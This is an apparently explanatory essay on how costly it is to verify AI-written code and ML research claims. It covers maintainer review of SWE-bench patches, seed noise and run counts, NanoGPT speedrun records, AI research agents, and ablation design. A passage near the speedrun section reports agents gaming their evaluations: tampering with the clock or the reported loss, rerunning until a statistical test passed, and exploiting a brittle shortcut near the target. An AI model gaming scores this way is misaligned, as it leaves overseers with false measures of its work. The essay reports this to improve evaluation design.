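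In a second, larger study, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 changes written by five AI models. Most of the changes had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each change. They accepted only 68% of the human-written changes. Some of the disagreement may come from standards that have changed since the original merge, but a single review is clearly a noisy check. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%.

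After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were still about 24 percentage points below the test scores, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Their reasons included poor style, damage to other parts of the project, and failure to fix the reported bug. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, many failures shifted from not passing the tests to passing them with badly written code. GPT-5 was considerably weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

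METR also converted the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about 50 minutes when judged by the tests and about 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers' decisions. The individual figures are uncertain because most SWE-bench tasks are short, but the large gap between them is the most reliable result of the analysis.

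The comparison put the models at a disadvantage because they got one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor would normally revise the change after a review. It also favored them, because METR asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, the most common fault in the 2025 study. METR expects that better instructions could fix many of the quality problems, and does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code.

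The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is also more than a year older than the one in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Somewhat more recent evidence comes from Senior SWE-Bench, which reports two scores. The basic score counts solutions that work, and the "tasteful" score also takes account of design and style. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, gives these results for July 2026:

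| Model | Basic | Tasteful | Tasteful as a share of basic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 46.5% | 29.1% | 63% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39.8% | 25.0% | 63% |
| Sonnet 5 | 39.5% | 17.4% | 44% |
| GPT-5.5 | 56.8% | 15.9% | 28% |

GPT-5.5 has the highest basic score and the lowest tasteful score. Someone choosing a model by test results alone would therefore have picked the one that produced the fewest solutions of acceptable quality.

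### Adding human review to the cost

Suppose an engineer spends 10 minutes describing a change to an agent and answering its questions, then waits one minute for the tests to run. If the tests are the only check, V is 1 minute and r is 0.1. If a colleague also reviews the change for 30 minutes, V rises to 31 minutes and r to 3.1, and the change takes 41 minutes of human time instead of 11.

If a better model cuts the engineer's 10 minutes to one, the total time for a change that needs only tests falls from 11 minutes to 2, which is 5.5 times as fast. The total time for the reviewed change falls from 41 minutes to 32, which is only about 1.3 times as fast.

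Rejected changes add to this time. If half the changes that pass the tests fail the review, and the engineer starts again each time, an accepted change takes 82 minutes on average. Repairing the failed half instead, at METR's estimate of 26 minutes each, brings the average down to 54 minutes. Writing the change by hand would take longer than 54 minutes if METR's 1.3 hours is typical, and a colleague would have to review that version too.

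Reviewing becomes a problem when everybody generates more code. An engineer who spends six hours a day on requests that take 10 minutes each produces 36 changes. Reviewing them properly takes 18 hours, so either the changes wait or the reviewers read less carefully.

### Anthropic's automated reviewer

Both problems have appeared at Anthropic, where engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes review as a bottleneck and reports customers saying that many proposed changes are skimmed rather than read closely. In response, the company built an automated reviewer that uses several AI agents at the same time. It now checks proposed changes to Anthropic's codebase for bugs, security flaws and other defects before they can merge.

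Before Anthropic introduced the tool, 16% of changes received substantive review comments, and afterwards 54% did. Humans still decide whether to approve changes. A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25 on average, according to a summary on the developer news site daily.dev, and Anthropic's engineers marked fewer than 1% of the tool's findings as incorrect. The low rate matters because false alarms take up the attention that the tool is supposed to save. If a human reviewer's time costs $100 an hour, the tool pays for itself if it saves them 9 to 15 minutes, or if it catches a bug that would have cost more than $25 to deal with later.

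Anthropic also ran the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, the company's chat website, before they reached users. That is a real gain, because all of those bugs had got past the engineers who wrote the code and whatever checks the company used at the time. But the test used old incidents, so it can't show how often busy engineers would have acted on the warnings, and Anthropic was measuring its own product.

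Better code from the model would leave reviewers fewer problems to find. Many of Anthropic's staff, though not all, think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and had roughly caught up by mid-2026. But companies review human code too, so parity with humans does not remove the need for review. Anthropic expects its engineers to stop writing code at that point and only review it. It warns that human review will become the limit on AI development if people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, and says it has already run into this limit as the amount of code has grown.

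### High-stakes changes

Careful review isn't worth its cost for every change. In the examples below, generation always takes 10 minutes of human time:

| Change | Check | V (minutes) | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script that draws one chart | Tests | 1 | 0.1 |
| Ordinary change to shared code | Tests and a 30-minute review | 31 | 3.1 |
| Change to the code for a large training run | Tests, two one-hour reviews and an hour spent writing extra tests | 181 | 18.1 |

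A review is worth doing if its chance of catching a serious bug, multiplied by the cost of that bug, is larger than the cost of the review. A 30-minute review costs $50 at $100 an hour, so if it catches a serious bug in one change out of 100, it is worth doing when that bug would cost more than $5,000. A one-day training run on 1,000 GPUs costs $72,000 at $3 per GPU-hour. If a bug would waste the whole run, three extra hours of checking, at $300, pay for themselves even if they catch such a bug in only one change out of 240.

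Some bugs do more damage than wasting a training run. If a mistake in a data script mixes test questions into the training data, the model's score goes up, and the team may believe the result and plan its next experiments around it. The script's tests can all pass because each file loads correctly. A one-hour trial run on eight GPUs costs $24 and is a sensible first step before anyone reads the code, but it mostly catches bugs that crash the program or stop the model from learning. To find the mixed-up data, someone has to think of comparing the test questions with the training data.

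## Claiming that a training setting is better

A test suite normally gives the same result every time it runs on the same code, but a trained model's score varies with the random seed. The gap between two training runs with identical settings can be as large as the gain from a better setting. It therefore often takes much more work to check whether one learning rate (how far the model's parameters move at each training step) beats another than to claim that it does. The same is true of other hyperparameters, the settings that a researcher chooses before training starts.

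### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose a researcher trains once with the old setting and once with the new one, and keeps the new one if it scores higher. A new setting that makes no difference will still score higher half the time. Zanolini and Le (2026), in *Who Moved the Frontier?*, tested this on a small model with a change that only renamed a variable, and the change passed the one-run check 8 times out of 20.

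Averaging several runs reduces the noise. Let s be the standard deviation of the score from run to run, d the true gain, and n the number of runs with each setting. The difference between the two averages then has a standard deviation of s√(2/n). Researchers commonly set two requirements:

- A useless change should rarely pass. At the 5% level, the measured difference has to be at least 1.96 of these standard deviations away from zero.
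- A real gain should usually pass. For that to happen 80% of the time (80% power), the true gain has to be another 0.84 standard deviations beyond that line.

Together they require d = 2.8 × s√(2/n), and solving for n gives

n ≈ 16 (s/d)²

| True gain d | Chance that one run of each ranks them correctly | Runs per setting | Runs in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2s | 92% | 4 | 8 |
| s | 76% | 16 | 32 |
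| s/2 | 64% | 63 | 126 |
| s/4 | 57% | 252 | 504 |

Halving the gain quadruples the number of runs. (The table uses the unrounded constant, 15.7. The smallest figures are slightly optimistic, because the researcher also has to estimate s from the same few runs.)

Suppose a training run costs $50, and someone runs a new setting once and compares the score with an existing baseline figure, so G is $50. If the gain is as large as s, a proper check takes 32 runs, so V is $1,600 and r is 32. If the gain is half as large, the check takes 126 runs, so V is $6,300 and r is 126. The runs are independent, though, so with enough GPUs they can all finish in the time of one, and r measured in elapsed time stays close to 1. Starting 32 runs also takes little more human attention than starting one.

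When most ideas fail, skipping the check lets through many useless settings. Suppose 100 of 1,000 new settings are better by s and the other 900 make no difference. If each setting is run once, about 76 of the good ones and 450 of the useless ones pass, so 86% of the settings that pass are useless. With 16 runs per setting, 80 good ones and about 22 useless ones pass.

Many researchers use just three seeds, which by the formula can reliably detect only gains of about 2.3s or more. *SERA* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, tested 78 experimental conditions with three seeds each. In several cases, different seeds led to opposite conclusions about which method was best. The paper recommends scepticism about gains below 2–3% measured with only three seeds, and notes that gains in this field are typically 1–3%.

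Researchers can reduce the number of runs by reusing a baseline that someone has already measured many times on the same machines and software. Only the new setting then needs fresh runs, and 8 are enough to detect a gain of s. Using the same seeds for both settings also helps if runs that share a seed tend to score high or low together. With a correlation of 0.75 between them, about 4 runs per setting are enough instead of 16. Changing the size of the model can remove this correlation, because the same seed then produces different initial weights.

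### Picking the winner

Researchers usually try more than one new setting. Suppose 50 settings are all as good as the baseline, and someone trains once with each. The best of the 50 scores will be about 2.2 standard deviations above the average by chance. A reader who sees only that score would probably find it convincing, but the gain will disappear when somebody trains with the same setting again. Searches for faster kernels have this problem too, but confirming the winner takes much less compute there.

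Significance tests don't remove the problem. In a two-sided test at the 5% level, a setting with no effect has a 2.5% chance of passing as an improvement, so the chance that at least one of 50 such settings passes is about 72%. Contest organisers therefore often use a stricter threshold. OpenAI's Parameter Golf, a contest to train small language models in under ten minutes, requires p < 0.01 and a minimum improvement in the score, according to the documentation page *record submissions*.

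The usual remedy is to rerun the best few settings on fresh seeds and ignore their first scores. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes an AI agent for aerospace control problems that does this automatically. The agent accepts an improvement only if the gain exceeds the seed noise by a set margin and the solution is feasible on every seed.

This two-stage approach also takes far fewer runs than testing every setting properly. Trying 50 settings once each, then running the best three and the baseline 16 times each, takes 114 runs, while running all 50 settings and the baseline 16 times each takes 816. But the two-stage approach can miss real improvements. If one setting is better than the baseline by s and the other 49 are equal to the baseline, the better setting has only a little over a one-in-four chance of reaching the top three.

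Agents now run such searches by themselves. In one test of *AutoScientists* (2026), nine cooperating agents improved a small language model. They kept 10.7% of their experiments and confirmed each refinement on several seeds. One accepted change lowered the error measure by only 0.00042, or 0.04%, and the agents confirmed it with a second seed. By the formula, two runs per setting can detect a gain that small only if the score varies by less than about 0.00015 between runs.

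### The NanoGPT speedrun

Public speed contests show how this kind of checking works. In the NanoGPT speedrun, which Keller Jordan started in 2024, contestants race to train a language model with 124 million parameters on eight H100 GPUs until its loss on a set of web text reaches 3.28. Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The first entry took 45 minutes.

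*Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) lets contestants change almost anything except the text data and certain compiler options. Because the loss varies between runs, they must supply enough logs to show at p < 0.01 that the average loss is at or below 3.28. A recipe whose average loss is above the target should produce logs that good less than 1% of the time. Testing against a fixed target takes fewer runs than comparing two recipes, because the target has no noise of its own.

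A record from May 2026 shows how much depends on exactly what the contestant claims. *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026) describes a small change to the model's attention step that allowed training to stop 30 steps earlier. The team ran each version ten times:

| Version | Steps | Time (seconds) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old record | 1,440 | 80.40 | 3.27941 |
| Old record, cut short | 1,410 | 78.76 | 3.28316 |
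| New record | 1,410 | 79.85 | 3.27865 |

The standard deviation of the loss between runs was 0.0009 to 0.0015. At 1,410 steps the change lowered the loss by 0.0045, more than four times the noise, so a few runs would have been enough to detect it. The time saving of 0.55 seconds is also well established. But the new record's loss is only 0.00076 lower than the old record's, about 0.6 standard deviations, and confirming that difference would take about 44 runs of each version. The post reports p ≈ 0.0014 for it, but that figure matches a test of the new loss against the 3.28 limit. Comparing the new loss with the old one gives p of about 0.2. The record is valid without this comparison, since the rules require only a loss below the limit and a shorter time.

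Hardware is another source of error. The old record's code took 80.4 seconds on the team's main machine and 85.9 seconds on a rented one, a gap ten times as large as the improvement. Contestants therefore time the old record again on their own machine, and the maintainer subtracts the measured saving from the official time. In one example from METR's July 2026 study of the contest, the official record was 86.10 seconds, but the contestant measured 86.74 for the same code and 86.22 for the new version. Without the repeat measurement, the saving of 0.52 seconds would have looked like a slowdown.

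All of this is affordable because the model is tiny. Ten runs of 80 seconds on eight GPUs take about 1.8 GPU-hours, or around $5 at $3 an hour, though compiling the code can multiply that cost. Finding an improvement takes far more work. METR estimates that a 1% speedup takes a human contributor about 16 hours, most of it spent on ideas that fail.

The test's reliability depends on the logs it is given, and Zanolini and Le point out that contestants decide how many runs to make and which logs to post. If a recipe's true average loss is exactly 3.28, one batch of runs has a 1% chance of passing, but someone who runs ten batches and posts the best has nearly a 10% chance.

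### How far AI agents got

A separate track of the speedrun counts training steps instead of seconds. Contestants can change only the optimizer (the rule that turns errors into parameter updates), its schedule, the starting values and some other hyperparameters. The AI company Prime Intellect let two agents work on this track for two weeks (*Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun*, 2026). They made about 10,000 runs and used about 14,000 H200 GPU-hours, so at $3 per GPU-hour an average run cost about $4. The better agent, which used Opus 4.7, got down to 2,930 steps, compared with a human baseline of 2,990.

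In August 2026 Prime Intellect repeated the experiment on a larger scale, with 153 agent runs and 18 models, and cut off the agents' internet access. According to its *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, the agents started from a tuned baseline that the contest's leaderboard had accepted at 3,250 steps. Prime Intellect's own check trained each recipe eight times, on seeds that the agents could not change, and required an average loss below 3.27859 instead of 3.28. This margin makes the chance of passing by luck about one in a thousand. The baseline passed this check only at 3,290 steps.

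Those 40 steps are 1.2% of the training run, but they matter a great deal when the gains are small. The table compares some of the models' best results with both figures:

| Model | Steps | Gain over 3,290 | Gain over 3,250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 2,726 | 564 | 524 |
| Opus 5 | 2,920 | 370 | 330 |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 272 | 232 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 248 | 208 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 56 | 16 |

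Someone who copied the baseline from the leaderboard would have underestimated GPT-5.5's gain by more than two thirds. An untuned baseline can lead to an overestimate instead, because it makes almost any new setting look good.

Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap between the baseline and the latest human record claim of 2,600 steps. Its best run took 8.7 days, while those of the other four models in the table took one to six days. Prime Intellect reports that Fable 5 and Opus 5 also led when every model had the same budget. None of the agents found a fundamentally new method. Most found similar ideas, and the better agents differed in how they ran experiments.

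Much of that difference came from how they handled noise. Weaker models often gave up on a whole family of ideas after one bad run. Stronger models repeated borderline results on three seeds, and did all eight runs only when a result looked likely to hold. Prime Intellect had given the agents a noise estimate that was slightly too large, and in 62 of about 100 runs the agent measured the noise itself. These runs were concentrated among the best results. In 42 runs the agent also discovered that repeating a recipe on the same seed changes the loss slightly, because GPU calculations are not perfectly repeatable. This variation is much smaller than that between seeds, so an agent that compares two recipes on a shared seed can detect smaller gains for the same money.

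The agents' performance also varies from run to run. Two runs of the same model with the same software were about 54 steps apart after 24 hours, so the 24-step gap between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol is weak evidence of which is the better researcher. *AlphaLab* (2026) reports similar variation in another research system. Five identical runs, each with a budget of 50 experiments, ended with error scores from 0.964 to 1.020, a spread about as wide as the gap between the system's best result and a simple baseline's. Comparing two such systems with 16 runs each would take 1,600 experiments.

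Fulcrum's CIFAR speedrun, the contest to train a small image classifier to 94% accuracy, is an example of a well-resourced check. During the search, the software scored each submission on 4 to 16 training runs. For the final comparison, the researchers ran each solution 200 times, which is enough to detect a gain of about 0.28 seconds. At roughly two seconds per run, 200 runs take under seven minutes on one GPU.

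Extra runs can't correct a poor starting point, however. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 failed to improve on the best published solution, so Fulcrum gave them an older one. The researchers had lengthened its training schedule so that it would reliably reach 94%. Both models measured gains of about 23%, mostly from shortening the schedule again.

### What the gains cost

METR (2026) classified the first 77 records of the main NanoGPT speedrun in April 2026. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31x speedup. Shallow and moderate ideas, such as tuning a hyperparameter or adopting a new library, produced roughly 21x of this. Four records credit an AI agent alongside a human, and METR rated all four as shallow to moderate. METR draws only weak conclusions from this because the sample is small and recent human records look similar.

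One of those agents discovered that the compiled code had been silently ignoring a setting for months. If anyone had compared different values of that setting during that time, any difference in their results would have been noise.

A list of records leaves out failed attempts, so it can't show what an agent's success cost. METR's July 2026 study accounts for that cost with an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a human produce the same improvement. The agent is better value only below that budget. The measure assumes that agents run out of good ideas faster than humans do, so humans catch up as the budget grows.

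To estimate the human labor, METR interviewed two prolific contributors, who recalled spending about 142 hours on six records that together gave a 9.8% improvement. It also asked an AI model to estimate the effort behind every record. METR estimated about 16 hours per 1% improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. Its estimates for all 82 records up to April 2026 add up to about 1,650 hours, or $250,000.

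METR then gave each of six models up to $10,000 and five days to improve a record from March 2026. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. If all the experiments count as checking, r in dollars was between about 2 and 9 for those runs, compared with under 0.4 for METR's kernel agents. METR thinks its setup was inefficient, so a better one would probably lower this ratio.

METR's staff took every solution that seemed to make progress and re-ran it more than 40 times. The gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared. Opus 4.8's final solution was about 1.5% faster than the starting point, with an expenditure horizon of $3,300, and GPT-5.5's was about 1% faster, with a horizon of $2,300. These horizons depend heavily on the estimate of human costs. If a 1% gain costs a human $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon is $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon is $14,400. At the low estimate, GPT-5.5's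 horizon is higher than Opus 4.8's.

METR concludes that autonomous agents had little effect on progress in the contest, since $3,300 is just over 1% of the $250,000 of human effort. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, because they started after humans had found the easy improvements, and early records cost only about $200 per 1% improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that the study did not include Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5. METR's figures probably understate what newer models can do, because Fable 5's gain was twice Opus 4.8's in Prime Intellect's results, although those come from a different track.

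Some agents tried to get a good score without improving the training. In early versions of METR's test, they tried to interfere with the clock or the reported loss, so METR moved the timing and scoring into files that the agents could not edit. *Progress over Points* (Jin, Hendryx and Nath, 2025) similarly protected its version of the speedrun by fixing the data and the loss function during scoring. In Prime Intellect's earlier experiments, agents kept adjusting the number of runs until they passed the statistical test, so the company now requires exactly eight runs.

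Other shortcuts broke no explicit rule. For example, one METR agent stopped updating part of the model it was training once the loss was within about 0.001 of the target. The contest's maintainer would have rejected this as brittle. He judged that about 70% of the two best models' ideas were good enough to accept, but those ideas accounted for only 50–60% of the speedup.

### Whether a small result holds on a large model

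A laboratory that trains models with hundreds of billions of parameters wants to know whether a setting will help at that scale. Jordan accepts that some speedrun tricks probably won't work on larger models, and that nobody can prove the rest always will. As partial evidence that the tricks can scale, he used the October 2024 recipe to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 12 times as many as in the contest. It matched the older GPT-2 model of that size on a language test and cost $233 to train, compared with $576 for Karpathy's version. The Muon optimizer, which came out of the speedrun, has since been used to train the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, according to METR.

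METR expects that tricks that help only small models will fail at larger scale, and cites research in which the biggest efficiency gains came from ideas whose benefits grow with scale. Small contests can also reject settings that would help a large model. The team that set the May 2026 record tried several optimizers that build up averages over many steps, and found that these optimizers needed more than 1,500 steps to warm up, which is longer than the whole contest run.

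Repeating the full comparison at scale is too expensive for most claims. If one large run costs $1 million, 16 runs of each setting cost $32 million. Even one run of each costs $2 million, and that can detect only gains of at least about four times the standard deviation between runs.

Researchers can instead test both settings at several smaller sizes and see how the gain changes, which *SERA* recommends as a check on reliability. Testing each setting 16 times at a thousandth of the full cost, four times at a hundredth and once at a tenth would cost $312,000 for both settings together, less than a third of the cost of one full run. A gain that holds or grows across the three sizes is much better evidence than a large gain at the smallest size. But researchers still have to extrapolate over the last factor of ten, and the most informative comparison, at a tenth of the full cost, rests on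 one run of each setting.

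## Showing by ablation which component matters

A new training method usually changes several things at once, such as the optimizer, the normalization and the training schedule. Once enough runs have confirmed that the method beats the baseline, researchers use ablations to test which change produced the gain. An ablation is an experiment that removes or changes one component and measures how much performance falls.

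A method can improve results for a reason other than the one given for it. PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, is best known for a rule that limits how far each update can change the model's behaviour. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, found that most of PPO's advantage over an older algorithm, TRPO, came from small details that appeared only in the code or as side notes to the main algorithm. Rerunning both algorithms would have confirmed the gain without showing its cause.

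Components also have smaller effects than the whole method, so they take more runs to measure. Suppose five components together raise the score by 2s, where s is the standard deviation between runs. By the formula for comparing two settings, four runs of the old method and four of the new one are enough to confirm the total gain. If each component contributes 0.4s, a fifth of the gain, the researcher needs 99 runs of the full method and 99 of each of the five reduced versions, for a total of 594 runs instead of 8.

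### Counting the runs

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) describes two basic designs. In a leave-one-out ablation, the researcher starts from the full method and removes one component at a time. In an add-one-in ablation, the researcher starts from the baseline and adds the components one after another. With k components and m seeds, either design takes m(k + 1) runs. Testing every combination takes m·2^k runs, because each component can be on or off. For five components and three seeds, the counts are:

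| Design | Versions | Runs | Runs with ten settings tried per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| One component at a time | 6 | 18 | 180 |
| Half of the combinations | 16 | 48 | 480 |
| Every combination | 32 | 96 | 960 |

The last column matters because researchers normally tune the learning rate and other hyperparameters for the full method. The reduced versions then run with the same settings and may score lower than they could, which makes the missing component look more important. The two-stage approach takes fewer runs. Each version needs ten single runs to find the best setting and three more with fresh seeds at that setting, for a total of 13 runs per version, or 78 for the one-at-a-time design.

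Removing a component can also make the model much smaller, and the smaller size may explain the drop in performance. *NanoResearch* (2026), an AI research agent, has a stored instruction to add a version with a matching number of parameters in such cases.

One compromise is to test half of the combinations, as *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) did by running 8 of the 16 for a system with four components. It chose the 8 so that the effect of a single component could not be confused with the joint effect of a pair, but the joint effects of some pairs cannot be separated from one another.

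The full design uses runs efficiently because each one gives information about every component. With one seed per combination, five components take 32 runs. Each component is present in 16 of them and absent from the other 16, which is enough to detect an average effect of s. The leave-one-out design needs 96 runs for the same precision. But the full design measures a component's average effect over all combinations, including ones nobody would use, and a researcher may care only about the effect within the finished method.

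### When components interact

The one-at-a-time designs can mislead when the effect of one component depends on another. Here are the scores of two invented methods, each with components A and B:

| Method | Neither | A only | B only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping components | 70 | 74 | 74 | 75 |
| Dependent components | 70 | 70 | 70 | 75 |

Both methods gain 5 points over the baseline. In the first, A and B do much the same job. Removing either one loses only 1 point, so both look unimportant in a leave-one-out ablation, but removing both loses all 5. An add-one-in ablation credits 4 points to whichever component is added first and 1 point to the other. In the second method, removing either component loses all 5 points, so the two appear to contribute 10 points between them, but adding either one alone to the baseline gains nothing.

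Testing the fourth version at three seeds takes only three more runs. Measuring the interaction precisely takes many more, because it combines four noisy averages instead of two. Detecting an interaction of size s takes about 128 runs, compared with 32 for a simple gain of the same size.

The gains from different components can overlap a lot in practice. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) measured the computation saved by several improvements to language models, separately and together, compared with an LSTM, an older type of network. Multiplying the separate savings predicts 21.7x, but the improvements together gave a saving of 7.9x.

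Dependence between components can also stop a researcher from testing one of them at all. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DAGLoop*, give the example of a component that builds a new representation of the data and a second that adds a training objective based on it. The representation may bring no gain by itself, and a researcher who rejects it for that reason never tests the objective, which is meaningless without the representation. Their system, in which an AI agent improves machine learning methods, first maps which components need which others. It then tests the objective by comparing both components together against the representation alone, and it judges the representation by whether it has the property that the objective needs.

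### Whether the result holds in other code

Even a careful ablation measures a component's contribution in one implementation and on particular tests. Narang, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, reimplemented more than 40 published changes to the Transformer in one Google codebase, with a baseline model of 223 million parameters. Most brought no meaningful improvement. The exceptions were mainly changes that were small, made the model larger or slower, or were first developed in the same codebase. The researchers asked the creators of 12 techniques to check the new code, and the six who replied all confirmed it was correct.

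Narang and colleagues kept the training settings fixed, which may have put some changes at a disadvantage. To test this, they tried 25 configurations of one variant, the Universal Transformer. Only two did better than the first attempt. The best lowered the loss from 2.40 to 2.265, compared with 2.182 for the ordinary Transformer. Retuning, with some help from a slightly larger model, closed about 60% of the gap, so the first comparison had picked the right winner but overstated its lead.

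Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with newer modifications and models of 1.2 billion parameters. They tested 19 modifications (their count of 20 includes the unmodified baseline). They scored each model on 12 language tests and ran the baseline on three seeds to measure the noise. Six modifications beat the baseline by more than two standard deviations, but only two remained significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. One of those two failed to train at 3 billion parameters on all three seeds.

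At 3 billion parameters, all seven promising modifications that finished training beat the baseline, by 0.009 to 0.017 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, the comparison used a single baseline run, so if that run was unusually poor, all seven gains were inflated. The baseline had improved since 2021 because it now included SwiGLU and RMSNorm, two of the changes that had worked for Narang and colleagues.

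In the same study, the gains from two changes to the attention step may overlap. At 1.2 billion parameters, the changes gained 0.005 and 0.004 separately but only 0.002 together. The shortfall is about twice the standard deviation of such an estimate, so it could be partly chance.

The choice of measure can change the conclusion too. Replacing the softmax function in the attention step with a sigmoid raised the loss by only 2.4% but lowered average accuracy by 16 percentage points. Judged by the loss alone, softmax would have seemed hardly to matter.

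### Three ways to check an ablation

A training run in the study by Zhao and colleagues took eight AI accelerators about 16 hours, which costs $384 at $3 per accelerator-hour. Suppose a researcher publishes a leave-one-out ablation of five components with three seeds, at the same cost per run. The 18 runs cost $6,912, which is G if the researcher's own time is left out. A checker could then do any of the following:

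| Check | Work | Cost | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reread the logged results | Two hours of reading | $200 | 0.03 |
| Rerun a few cells | Full method and one reduced version, three seeds each | $2,304 | 0.33 |
| Rerun the table with retuned versions | 180 runs | $69,120 | 10 |

At 3 billion parameters, each run takes about three days on two such machines and costs about $3,456, so the third check would cost over $600,000.

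Rereading reveals results that don't match the experiments and combinations that nobody ran. It requires the logs as well as the published table, because published reports "only show what worked", according to Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025). *Act As a Real Researcher* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 82 research tasks, several of which involve such checks. In one, an AI agent gets an invented paper excerpt and 150 training logs. The method has three components, A, B and C, and according to the excerpt, removing A hurts "across all configurations". But the logs cover only six of the eight combinations, with 25 seeds each. Both missing combinations include B without A, so the results don't show whether B would have done just as well without A. Noticing this takes a few minutes, and running the two missing combinations at three seeds each takes six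 runs.

AI agents are unreliable at this kind of reading, at least on this benchmark. The best setup, which used Claude Opus 4.7, passed 68.3% of all tasks. Of the 20 setups, 80% passed an interaction-discovery task, but only one noticed that all the numbers in a submitted dataset ended in the same digits, a sign that somebody had made them up.

Rerunning a few cells can reveal results that depended on a lucky seed or that the code no longer reproduces. It makes sense to start with the cell that the main claim depends on. But a rerun repeats any error in the code. If the switch that turns off a component does nothing, like the ignored setting in the NanoGPT speedrun, the ablation will show no effect in every rerun.

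Only the third check deals with reduced versions that ran with unsuitable settings. Even that check doesn't detect overlapping components unless the checker adds combinations missing from the original table.

### Ablations by AI agents

Planning an ablation takes judgement about which components matter and what could sensibly replace each one. *AblationBench* (Abramovich and Chechik, 2025) tests how well language models do this, using two tasks. In the first, which covers 83 papers, a model reads a paper up to the end of its method section and proposes five ablations, which AI judges compare with those in the paper. In the second, which covers 350 conference submissions, a model reads the full submission and proposes two missing ablations, which the judges compare with those the reviewers requested.

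In an updated version with newer models, the best system, GPT-5.4, found 45% of the original ablations on average across the two tasks. On a sample from the first task, ten doctoral students scored 0.66 on F1, which combines the share of original ablations found with the share of proposals that match one, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.43. Models were better at proposing to remove a component than at proposing a replacement, where they often just suggested different hyperparameters.

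The benchmark counts a proposed ablation as wrong if it isn't in the paper, even if it is a good idea. This rule explains little of the gap. Abramovich and Chechik examined 105 proposals by GPT-5.4. Of these, 58 matched the paper's ablations, and only 7 of the other 47 were valuable. Newer models may do better.

Models can also leave out the most important test. In one failure that human experts analysed for *AbGen* (2025), another benchmark, every version in the proposed ablation used the same probability distribution, so the ablation would not have tested that core part of the method.

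Agents have done better at running ablations than at planning them. *AblateCell* (Xia, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that runs ablations on models that predict how cells respond to genetic changes. It completed 92% of its ablation tasks, while human experts with a two-hour limit per task completed 80%. The effects were often large. For example, removing one component of the GEARS model raised its error by 89.7%, which is much easier to detect than the gains of a fraction of a point in language model training.

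An ablation can also show that a method is more complicated than it needs to be. Removing one component of another cell model lowered its error by 2.86%. *ScientistTwo* (2026), an autonomous research system, uses ablation results to revise its methods. One agent plans the ablations, another runs them, and a third decides whether to change the method. If the method changes, the system plans new ablations. *DAGLoop* also revises its methods using ablations. It scored 0.646 on average over 36 optimization and model-building tasks, compared with 0.583 for a simpler agent with the same language model. This compares two whole systems, so it doesn't show by itself that the dependency-aware ablations caused the gain.

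AblateCell used about $6.30 of language model calls and 45 minutes per task, not counting training and running the cell models. That is less than 0.1% of the $6,912 in the earlier example, so cheaper planning and coding would barely reduce the cost of an ablation on that scale. An agent can save more by choosing which experiments to run. AblateCell chooses each experiment based on the results so far, and its list of the five most important components agreed 93% with the experts' list, compared with 53% when it chose experiments at random. But it removes only one component at a time, so it could rank two overlapping components as unimportant.

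## Claiming that a new method beats existing ones

An ablation shows which parts of a method produce its gain. Papers on new methods usually make the broader claim that people should use the new method instead of their current one. This claim has several parts, and a paper can look complete with most of them unchecked.

Suppose a researcher develops a new training method with 60 runs of a small model at $50 each. G is then $3,000, leaving out the researcher's time. If three existing methods do the same job, the full set of checks looks like this:

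| What the claim asserts | Check | Runs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The method scores higher than one existing method | 16 runs of each | 32 | $1,600 |
| The existing methods were well tuned | Try 60 settings for each of the three, then run the best setting 16 times | 228 | $11,400 |
| It also wins on other tasks | Tune and run all four methods on four more tasks | 1,216 | $60,800 |
| It wins at the scale that matters | One run of the new method and one of its best rival, on a model that costs 200 times as much to train | 2 | $20,000 |
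| It wins for the stated reason | Leave-one-out ablation of five components, three seeds | 18 | $900 |

The total is $94,700, so r is about 32. The 1,140 trial runs used only to find good settings cost $57,000, more than everything else combined.

Tuning takes many runs because their number is the product of the numbers of methods, tasks and settings. Researchers do much of the new method's tuning while developing it, but each baseline needs fresh runs, and a better baseline can only shrink the gain they hope to report. It is also hard to know when to stop, because a better setting may always remain untried.

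### The dispute over AdamW

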